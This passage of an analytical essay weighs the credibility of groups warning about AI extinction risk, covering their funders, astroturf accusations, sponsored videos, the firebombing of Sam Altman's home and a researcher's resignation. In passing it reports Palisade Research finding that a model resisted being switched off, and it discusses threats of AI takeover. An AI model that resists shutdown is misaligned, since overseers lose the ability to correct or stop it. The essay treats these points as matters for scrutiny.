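| Honest labelling | Mark conjecture as conjecture; appoint a devil's advocate | Cheap for any group |

Advocates could object that the code is meant for people who claim AI is safe. Navaie wants every claim that an AI is safe scrutinised as though it were false, because a mistake could be irreversible. On this view, a mistaken warning carries no such risk, so AI companies should bear the burden of proof. That is a good argument for demanding more evidence from a company before it releases a powerful system, but a group that wants a halt should still match its confidence to its evidence.

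A group that adopted the code alone might also put itself at a disadvantage. Navaie recognises this as a coordination problem, in which the first group to be open loses out while rivals go on making bolder claims. But several of the principles would do a group very little harm. The AI Futures Project has already shown, in its dealings with titotal, that a group can help a critic and survive the criticism.

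In 2016, Open Philanthropy paid specialists to review MIRI's mathematics. A similar panel could examine *The Problem*, with MIRI choosing half of its members and critics such as Thorstad choosing the other half. It would need to include machine-learning researchers from outside the community and people who study human behavior. MIRI could then publish the panel's objections alongside the argument, including any it couldn't answer.

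## Do funding and motive discredit the warnings?

Most of the money for groups that warn about advanced AI comes from a few very rich people who already think AI is dangerous. Critics say this money explains the warnings better than the evidence does. They accuse the groups of serving AI companies, staging grassroots protests and buying opinions. President Trump went further in September 2026, writing that the people giving these warnings work for others who "do not have the best interests of the United States in mind", according to Hindustan Times' *'Will be bigger than internet'*. He didn't say who those others are, but the main funders publish figures that anyone can check.

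### Who pays

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the 2016 reviews of MIRI's research. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds, put the funder's spending on advanced AI since January 2024 at more than $205 million. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives much higher figures of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. Transformer may have counted only the grants that Coefficient Giving had already published.

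Coefficient Giving's totals cover technical research, security and bringing people into the field, so the money goes mostly to researchers, not campaigners. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. It also renewed its support for Epoch AI with $68 million over three years. Epoch's test of leading models on office work is some of the sceptics' best evidence, so the groups Coefficient Giving funds do not produce only alarming results.

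Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune at Skype, gives more of his money directly to the groups that warn the public. In Tallinn (2025), in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, he reports $51 million in grants for 2024. He had promised at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price for a unit of the cryptocurrency ether, which came to $42 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants from him for the next year's round. About 17% of it was for four of the groups:

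| Group | Recommended | Part that depended on matching gifts from others |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 | $500,000 |
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 |
| Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | $928,000 |
| Center for AI Safety, with its lobbying arm | $1,061,000 | None |

Tallinn's evaluators estimate how much good extra money would do at each group, and he decides how far to trust each evaluator. Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who run MIRI, were two of the six evaluators on the main panel in 2025. Their role looks like a conflict of interest, though the main panel recommended only $46,000 for MIRI. About 97% of MIRI's money came from a separate panel of three, which included Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi. The main panel also recommended $1.53 million for the AI Futures Project and $1.245 million for the organisation that runs LessWrong, so the leaders of one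 group in this community help decide how much money other groups in it get.

The Future of Life Institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach, according to its *Finances*. It refuses donations from AI companies. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who gave it Shiba Inu tokens in 2021. BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute* reports that the institute sold them for about $500 million, though he had expected $25 million at most. Buterin has since distanced himself from the institute because it turned to political campaigning. His complaint supports the institute's statement that he has no say in its decisions. An endowment that size protects the institute from donor pressure, but it also makes it hard for any donor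 to change the institute's course.

Several funders also have a stake in Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Macroscopic Ventures, a non-profit that gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, invested in the company's first two large funding rounds, according to its EA Forum page. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects more such money, as many AI company employees who care about safety become very rich when their employers go public and spend some of the money on politics.

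### When does a motive count against a claim?

A person's interests affect how much weight their testimony deserves, which is why Goldman included interests among his tests. In the earlier example, an outsider's estimate rises from 10% to 25% when an expert endorses a warning. If the outsider then learns that the expert's employer would have demanded the same statement whether or not it was true, the estimate should return to 10%. It should not fall below 10%, because the payment is not evidence about AI. Critics who call a warning false because somebody paid for it mistakenly treat the payment as such evidence.

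A speaker's interests matter most when listeners have only the speaker's word, as with Jacob Coxon's claim about what AI developers privately believe or MIRI's 90% estimate. Interests matter less for an experiment that anyone can repeat. If Palisade Research reports that a model resisted being switched off, the group's funding is a good reason to repeat the test, and the new result then matters more than who funded the original.

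If a group has a strong motive and plenty of money to find proof of a claim but has found little, that can also be evidence against the claim, because the group would publish the best evidence it had. A sceptic could fairly have argued this before the Hugging Face break-in, and the argument still has some force against MIRI's claim that AIs will have lasting goals of their own.

Funders can make a view look more common among researchers than it is by hiring people who already hold it. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers think AI could cause extinction, and a funder who agrees hires 15 of them and five of the others. Three-quarters of the funded researchers hold that view, compared with a fifth of all 100, though nobody has lied or changed their mind. Repeating the funded researchers' experiments wouldn't reveal this bias. Surveys that also reach researchers who don't work on safety, such as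 those by AI Impacts, are a better check.

### Do the groups work for AI companies?

David Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested in September 2026 that the latest warnings were a "psyop", a coordinated campaign of manipulation. Basu reports that they linked it to the coming election and to competition from open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. Others say that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful, or that they want rules only large firms can afford, which economists call regulatory capture. A safety law that cost every developer $50 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million.

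Sayer Ji's newsletter article *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (2026) applies the theory to ControlAI. It argues that the group was behind bills in Britain and the United States to ban superintelligence, and that the group's only publicly named funder led Anthropic's first large funding round. Ji later corrected the title's claim, because ControlAI had written the British bill but only advised on the American one. It is fair to complain that neither sponsor's press materials said who had written the bill, although the British sponsor did thank ControlAI in Parliament.

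But the bans would apply to Anthropic too, and the American bill proposes a 20-year penalty for breaking them. An investor who wanted Anthropic to win the race would be unlikely to fund a law that bars the company from finishing it. The theory better fits milder rules such as compulsory testing, because large companies can absorb the cost. It is a reason to look closely at who designs a testing law, but a weak objection to MIRI and PauseAI, which want all the companies to stop.

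Trump's argument contradicts the theory that AI companies ask for regulation to make money. According to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant to show that the warnings were dishonest, but if the rules would ruin the companies, profit can't be the reason they are asking for them.

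Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, blames effective altruism instead. According to The Free Press Journal, he argued that the movement's followers want to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. He cited Sam Bankman-Fried, who promised to give away his cryptocurrency fortune to protect humanity and went to prison for stealing billions from his customers. That fraud is a good reason to check the accounts of anyone who raises money to protect humanity, but it isn't evidence about AI. MIRI was also giving its warning before effective altruism had a name.

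Scott Alexander answered these charges in an October 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. He argued that the heads of AI companies had given the same warnings before they had AI companies to promote. Dario Amodei was debating the risk with Yudkowsky in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. Elon Musk said in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon". Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Alexander also argued that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried, and that a plot to promote the companies this way would be stupid.

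The dates are good evidence that the founders' fear is sincere, but sincere founders can still want rules that suit their own businesses. In the same 2015 post, Altman wrote that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in 2023, the year he founded his own AI company, xAI. Alexander's claim about independent experts also goes beyond his evidence, because the survey he cites reached too few people at the leading companies to show whether their staff are more or less worried than academics. And Alexander has an interest of his own, since he helped write *AI 2027*.

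Employees who resign are better witnesses, because speaking out costs them money. Alexander says that Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars when he left Anthropic, and that Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million when he left OpenAI and refused to promise not to criticise it. Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at the leading companies since 2023. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (thezvi) points out that companies using fear as marketing would not discourage their own staff from talking about it. Obsolete adds that no staged campaign could have won Coxon more than 100 million views in a day. Those views show that many people wanted to hear the message, but the evidence of Coxon's sincerity is the shares he gave up.

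Some people inside the movement have the opposite worry, that ties to AI companies have made the groups too gentle. Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety were too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. *What just happened?*, an essay on the movement's forum, also criticises the community's long unwillingness to challenge AI companies. Donors who own Anthropic shares have more to gain from this reluctance than from a panic that leads to a ban.

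But the groups don't always do what the industry wants. Leicht describes a draft bill in Congress that would have strengthened federal oversight of the most advanced AI in exchange for overriding many state laws, as the industry had long wanted. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against one of its two authors. Leicht liked the bill and thinks the groups should have been more open to it. The episode doesn't show, however, that the groups are independent of Anthropic, which has also put money into this small circle of organisations.

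AI ethics researchers call talk of extinction a distraction from present harms, and the European advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch accuses the industry of using it as one. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* notes that a 2021 European Commission document didn't mention societal collapse among AI's risks, whereas in 2023 the Commission's president was repeating a public letter about extinction. Politicians did turn their attention to extinction, but they didn't stop addressing present harms. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, with rules on present uses such as hiring software.

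### Was Humans First a real movement?

Campaigners call a protest movement "astroturf" when it looks like the work of ordinary people but a hidden sponsor set it up. The best-known such accusation concerns Humans First. Two staff members of the Center for AI Safety, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, incorporated it in California in January 2026, and the center lent it money to get started. In March it presented itself as a nonpartisan movement of everyday people.

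That month The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* pointed out that the group's website didn't mention these founders, and added that nearly everyone on its Instagram account had worked for organisations close to effective altruism. In April Humans First dropped its left-wing half and became openly conservative. Its new chair was Amy Kremer, a Trump supporter who had helped to build the Tea Party movement. The Dossier took this as proof that the group was astroturf, arguing that a genuine movement could not change its politics over a weekend.

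Kremer said that left and right talk and organise too differently to share one organisation. The change of politics fits her account about as well as it fits The Dossier's. Her answer about money is incomplete. She told the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that Humans First had taken nothing from Moskovitz, and that he had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years. But Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that his foundation gave the center more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. Humans First still hadn't repaid the center's loan by the summer, and Kremer wouldn't disclose its size.

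The Washington Examiner also repeats an estimate by a conservative group, the Bull Moose Project, that effective altruists spent $5.9 billion in six years. That figure includes left-of-centre political causes and many kinds of charitable grants, though readers could easily take it for spending on AI campaigns. Coefficient Giving's AI total for 2024 and 2025 was less than a tenth of it.

The two fullest accounts of Humans First, in Transformer and The Dossier, both come from interested parties. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving. The Dossier's publisher, Jordan Schachtel, is a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, and Transformer places him among the accelerationists. The two outlets agree that the center's staff created the group, so that is the safest part of the story.

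The people who came to Humans First's protests were real, however. In July, Transformer's reporter met more than 30 people demonstrating against a planned data centre in New Jersey. They included Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties, and most knew little about the group beyond its name. A local organiser, Renee Spaziani, had joined after seeing an advertisement on Facebook, though Transformer found no record that Humans First had paid for it. One critic's claim that photographs of the protesters were AI-generated was apparently wrong.

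Neither side can use these crowds as evidence about extinction. The protesters came to stop a data centre, and even Joe Allen, a conservative writer who helped found Humans First, has never believed AI will lead to humanity's ruin. The Center for AI Safety could have avoided much of the suspicion by putting its name and the size of its loan on the group's website from the start.

### Paid videos

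ControlAI pays popular video-makers because few people watch its own channel. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that the channel's videos had drawn just over 8,000 views in total since the start of 2025. One paid YouTube video by another creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's science programme *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects through a programme it began in 2025, and the application form mentions spending $100,000 a month. In February 2026 it began an advertising campaign in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with several hundred thousand to several million dollars for each state. The Future of Life Institute (2026) mentioned children, jobs, privacy and health care when it announced the campaign. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported experienced creators for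 eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their posts were about AI's effects on society, which could include automation at work as well as catastrophe.

None of this proves that the creators sold their opinions. Green took ControlAI's money and still told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". He had also interviewed critics of AI hype on his personal channel, without a sponsor. ControlAI paid to reach his audience and to choose the subject.

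A sponsor's choice of subject still matters. If a group sponsors ten creators to discuss extinction, viewers will see ten videos that might not otherwise exist, and may conclude that worry is spreading by itself when the number of videos reflects the group's budget. By the spring of 2026, the sponsorship had changed few minds. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships. This finding is more credible because the foundation had good reason to hope for a different one.

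### The industry's money

Companies that want fewer rules spend heavily too. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It has $100 million, and its backers include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Coefficient Giving expects to spend ten times as much in 2026, but mostly on research, so the two sums aren't directly comparable. According to Leicht, industry spending has already led some candidates to avoid the subject of AI.

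*A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI* describes a campaign by Build American AI, a group tied to Leading the Future that doesn't disclose its donors. The group paid lifestyle influencers to praise American AI. One of them, Melissa Strahle, told her 1.4 million followers in April 2026 that AI let her focus on what mattered most. She labelled the video as an advertisement but didn't name the sponsor. Viewers knew she had been paid, but they couldn't tell that the sponsor was connected to AI companies, and they needed to know that to discount the message. Safety groups should also have the creators they pay name the sponsor in the video itself.

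The people who call the warnings a hoax also have interests. Trump's financial disclosures for 2026 show that he spent millions of dollars on shares in companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle, according to The New Republic. Sacks has started an AI super PAC of his own, and Sankar's company sells AI software. An outsider should therefore give little weight to their claim that the danger is invented. But neither their investments nor Tallinn's grants affect whether the danger is real.

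Checking whether someone's view came before their financial interest, as Alexander does, can clear sceptics as well as founders. He mentions that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried about extinction, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion. LeCun dismissed these fears for years before he had that company, so it can't be the reason. But he worked for Meta for much of that time, so his arguments deserve the same scrutiny as those of Amodei, who was worried before he worked in AI and later founded a company to build it.

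## How does the manner of campaigning affect credibility?

Advocates who believe that AI will probably kill everyone can say so and risk sounding absurd, or say something milder and risk nobody seeing the urgency. The groups and their supporters disagree about which approach damages their credibility more.

### Plain words or respectable ones

When MIRI turned to the public, several people advised its communications manager to be more diplomatic. They said a newcomer to politics should build up status and not risk it by being weird. MIRI rejected this advice in its 2024 communications strategy. It wrote that other groups were already taking the pragmatic line, although many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI, and that audiences had grown numb to politicians' careful phrasing. Its main reason was that it wants governments to shut down the most advanced AI development worldwide, and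 it thought a moderate message would never move anyone to do something so drastic. MIRI accepted that it "may be discounted or uninvited in the short term" and hoped that a reputation for straight talk would last longer.

MIRI also neither expected to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts nor thought it needed to, although outsiders look for that endorsement. It still wanted to argue with very technical people, because it thought only they could hold it to a high standard.

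*Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, by a former English teacher who joined the communications team, describes the rules its staff follow. They try to sound exactly as alarmed as they think the situation warrants, label their guesses as guesses, and ask only for what they think is necessary, rather than asking for more and then compromising. "Respectability may be overrated, but credibility is not," he writes. These rules make MIRI easier to interpret, since listeners need not wonder whether an estimate of 90% is a bargaining position, but they don't make the estimate accurate. Yudkowsky's forecasting record suggests that overconfidence is a likelier fault than insincerity.

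One reader who admired the plain speaking objected to the certainty. This reader argued that saying "if we build it we all die" lets opponents mock the speaker as a fool or a liar, and damages the whole movement's credibility. They preferred saying that experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is, that nobody knows, and that the companies won't stop to find out unless the public makes them. They added that a spokesperson who gives only their own estimate looks insular. They thought a 50% chance of everyone dying should be alarming enough, but then conceded that some people would hear 50% and say "roll the dice".

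A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that MIRI speaks only for itself and has never claimed to represent a consensus. That is true, and MIRI labels its 90% estimate as its own view. But a legislator who hears only from MIRI would not know that the median estimate among 59 leaders in AI safety and related work was 25%, which MIRI could mention in one sentence.

Some simple arithmetic shows why MIRI might still prefer the higher number. Suppose a listener starts out thinking the chance of catastrophe is 1%, and moves towards the speaker's figure by a fraction w, which measures trust:

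new belief = (1 − w) × 1% + w × speaker's figure

A speaker who says 10% and has a trust of 0.5 leaves the listener at 5.5%. A speaker who says 90% also leaves the listener at about 5.5% with a trust of only 0.05, so the blunter speaker can lose nine-tenths of the audience's trust and still cause as much alarm. But MIRI also wants legislators to believe what it tells them about monitoring computer chips and enforcing a treaty, and a speaker with a trust of 0.05 would have almost no influence on those subjects. Real listeners may also ignore a figure they find ridiculous, which would make their trust zero.

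The magazine Palladium makes a hostile objection that applies whatever tone campaigners use, because it concerns what happens when people believe them. It argues that the "AI Doomers" inspired the founding of OpenAI and its rivals by persuading people that superintelligence was achievable and enormously powerful, and that persuading governments of the same thing will lead them to build it for their armies. The first claim has some support, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped motivate OpenAI's founders, but the claim about governments is a guess.

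### One evening at Harvard

MIRI's president, Nate Soares, presented the blunt version of the group's warning at a public book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing might be easier to align. Audience questions took another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares attendees' answers to the same anonymous questions before and after the event.

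About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose from seven bands, so the median could shift by a whole band when a few of them changed their answers, and 54 of the 89 chose the same band both times.

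| Earlier familiarity with the subject (own description) | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The audience chose to attend an evening talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and arrived with a median risk estimate of 50%, ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. The blunt title didn't deter them, but the study can't show how many others it did deter. It also had no comparison audience that heard a milder talk, so it can't show whether a milder talk would have worked better. Kestin and Soares asked people what they believed about AI, but not whether they trusted Soares, who was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. They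 acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker argue that the risk is high may feel pressure to report a high estimate.

The newcomers' answers moved furthest, and their confidence also rose most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after about an hour. This is encouraging for campaigners but a reason for others to be cautious, because newcomers are the least able to notice a weak step in the argument. Two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, both downward. This is only a hint of an opposite effect, because two people who were equally likely to move either way would both move down a quarter of the time.

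### What experiments on scientists add

Experiments on trust are more relevant to advocacy groups, though nearly all of them concern scientists. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans one of six versions of a social media post by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a bare statement of findings to an endorsement of a particular policy. People rated the scientist about equally credible in five versions, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, but less credible when he called for more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ between versions.

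Calling for a law therefore doesn't necessarily reduce a speaker's credibility, but calling for certain laws may. Kotcher and colleagues tested only two policies, so they couldn't establish whether advocating nuclear power reduced credibility because it was unpopular, because it was an odd thing for a climate scientist to want, or for some other reason. If unpopularity was the cause, the groups are in a fairly good position, because a national poll quoted by thezvi in the autumn of 2026 found that nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development.

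The result applies poorly to AI advocacy groups in other ways. Kotcher's scientist started with a reputation as a neutral expert, which PauseAI lacks. Climate scientists also broadly agree with one another, while PauseAI's listeners can easily find an AI professor who thinks it is wrong. The experiment measured reactions to a single post, whereas a legislator may deal with ControlAI for years.

Scientists can lose trust by taking a party's side. Floyd Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, told some Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who learned this trusted the journal much less and were less willing to get information about COVID-19 from it. Biden supporters' views of the journal hardly changed, and the endorsement didn't change opinions of the candidates. This supports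 MIRI's rule that its staff keep party politics out of their work. Humans First took the opposite approach, starting as nonpartisan and becoming openly conservative.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020), reports five experiments on how stating uncertainty affects trust, one of them run on the BBC's news website. Some readers saw a plain figure on a subject such as unemployment or migration, and others saw the same figure with its uncertainty. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was given in words instead of a numerical range.

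So MIRI would probably lose little by admitting how far experts disagree. The evidence doesn't support the sympathetic reader's stronger claim, that admitting it would be "vastly more credible", because trust didn't rise either. An unemployment rate that might be off by a fraction of a point is also very different from a chance of extinction that might be 1% or 99%. A researcher could settle much of this cheaply by sending randomly chosen people one of two letters and asking how much they trust the sender. The letters would be identical except that one would give MIRI's 90% and the other would give the full range of expert estimates.

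### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), federal officials alleged that he was carrying a document about humanity's "impending extinction" by AI and had written that he planned to kill Altman. According to The News International's *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn*, his lawyer and parents say he was having a severe mental health crisis.

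Reporters soon found that the man suspected of attacking Sam Altman's home had posted on PauseAI's public Discord chat server. The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026) called him a likely follower of the group and quoted a message from the previous December: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A moderator warned him at the time that calls for violence would get him banned. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemned the attack and said that he had posted 34 messages in about two years, held no role and attended no events. The group also disclosed that a moderator had started deleting his messages before colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

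His presence on the server is very weak evidence against PauseAI. Anybody could join, and a person terrified of extinction from AI would look for others who talked about it, whether or not they influenced him. The group's response to what it could see is better evidence. It had warned him four months earlier over a message that contained no explicit threat.

PauseAI had also parted with people who wanted to break the law. The journalist Sharon Goldman (2026) explains in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch, expelled two activists who then founded a separate group, Stop AI. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers told police that one of the two had threatened to murder people at its offices. Stop AI says it removed both men that year and has always been nonviolent. The suspect in the Altman case had posted on Stop AI's forum too.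 He asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was told that it would, and posted nothing more. The similar names make the two groups easy to confuse, and critics who treat them as one movement give PauseAI no credit for the expulsions.

Whether the groups' language makes violence more likely is a fair but separate question. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, told Sharon Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers "even without explicit calls for violence". A White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, wrote that "doomers" should look at what they had "helped incite". But Altman and other AI executives have publicly said that AI could end in mass destruction, so on Krishnan's reasoning they share the blame. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against grouping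 peaceful campaigners with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thinks ignoring the campaigners' concerns breeds resentment, which at the margins can become violence.

A belief isn't false just because it leads someone to commit a crime, and Eliezer Yudkowsky mocks that inference in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026). He also argues that private violence would fail, because other researchers would soon replace anyone it removed and other companies would buy the same chips. In his view, only a worldwide ban would help, and only governments can impose one. He compares the attacker's reasoning to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which wouldn't work however desperate the parent was. PauseAI's flat prohibition on violence is the safer message for a frightened 20-year-old, since it doesn't depend on his following an argument about supply and demand.

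Yudkowsky's wording is the best-known example of how plain speech can damage an advocate's credibility. In *Time* magazine in 2023 he wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if somebody defied an international ban. He complains that opponents turned this into a call to bomb data centres. A state enforcing a treaty it has announced in advance is different from an individual firebombing a building. He also gives a good reason for being explicit, which is that wars have begun because one country misread another's polite warnings. But his sentence is easy to misuse, and it is alarming even when quoted accurately.

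Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, argued that even when leaders of the pause movement condemn violence, their words resemble a stock tipster's "this is not financial advice" disclaimer, according to a summary in The AI Daily Brief. He added that some people in the movement call opponents like him murderers and traitors. Campaigners could easily drop such accusations, since they can warn that AI may kill everyone without calling anyone a murderer. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, rejected the idea that the safety community was to blame. But he told the *Washington Post*, in a report reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that preventing radicalisation had to be "an active, ongoing effort".

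Transformer argued instead that the movement had warned the public before building a broad coalition through which frightened or angry people could act. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco that March had drawn a couple of hundred people at most, some carrying signs that few passers-by would have understood. After the attack, strangers on Instagram and Reddit cheered. PauseAI also justifies its existence by arguing that such people need a way to act. It may be right, but nobody has measured whether joining a protest group makes a desperate person calmer.

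### Why Congress listened to Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a long post on X. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Nothing in the warning itself was new to readers of MIRI. Other insiders had also resigned with warnings, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares how far their posts spread:

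| | Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | "The world is in peril" | Companies are racing to superintelligence, and their staff fear it could kill everyone |
| Public opinion on data centres | Barely an issue | Just turning hostile | Clear majority opposed |
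| Hugging Face break-in | Two years away | Five months away | Two months earlier |
| Views | 6.1 million | About 1 million in 48 hours | More than 100 million within days |

All three were insiders, so inside status alone can't explain why Coxon's post drew at least 16 times as many views as Leike's. But it did make his evidence useful, because his most striking claim was about what his colleagues privately believed, which he was in a position to know and MIRI was not. Two current employees publicly backed much of his account, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. One of them, Samuel Marks, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Coxon had less of an advantage in forecasting. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, but experience of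 training models doesn't make anyone a proven judge of that. Many of his readers probably didn't separate this forecast from his claim about his colleagues' beliefs.

Resigning may have helped people believe him, though Leike and Sharma resigned too. Shahzeen Attari and colleagues (2016) found in *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice* that Americans trusted a researcher's advice on saving energy less if they heard that the researcher used a lot of energy. People who say that AI may kill everyone while they work on building it have a similar problem.

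Coxon was also blunter than either of them. He wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. MIRI made the same complaint about its allies in 2024, and the response to his post suggests that the public will listen to someone who drops the careful phrasing. Yet Coxon wrote that AI *could* kill everyone, and the figure that circulated with his post was a colleague's estimate of more than 10%. He spoke plainly while admitting doubt, which is roughly what MIRI's sympathetic reader had recommended.

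Senator Ted Cruz's explanation of his alarm offers some evidence about the role of the messenger. He recalled on television that he had interviewed Elon Musk on his podcast the year before and asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Musk answered 10 to 20%, according to International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Cruz had therefore already heard a higher figure from one of the most famous people in the industry, so something other than the number or the speaker's prominence had changed by September.

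The incidents are a plausible explanation for the rush for meetings. On 16 September a bipartisan group of House members urged their leaders to respond to "warning shots before true catastrophes occur" (FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, 2026). *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* (Camden, 2026) connects their demand to the break-in at Hugging Face. But the break-in happened in July, and the rush for meetings came after Coxon's post. The incident made his warning easier to believe, and he gave reporters a person to interview.

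Lichtenberg puts more weight on timing. By September, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. People who were already angry at AI companies had a reason to pass on an accusation against them. He also describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, regardless of the evidence. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 100 million views are not evidence that Coxon is right or wrong.

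There is only one success to study, and the messenger, the wording, the incidents and the public mood all differed at once, so nobody can measure how much each contributed. The comparison with Sharma suggests that a resignation in a quieter month, before the break-in, would have drawn much less attention, and that the groups can't reproduce the effect by finding another defector.

Coxon's warning helped some outsiders more than others. The five witnesses at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents included the heads of the evaluators METR and Apollo Research and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, but nobody from MIRI or PauseAI. Soares's crowded meeting was private. The pollster David Shor found that voters' concern about AI had grown as much in one week as in the previous year, but AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

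According to thezvi, Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, took up the danger of advanced AI after reading MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and so was ready to act when the break-in and the resignation came. Nobody has counted the members of Congress who read the book and were not persuaded.
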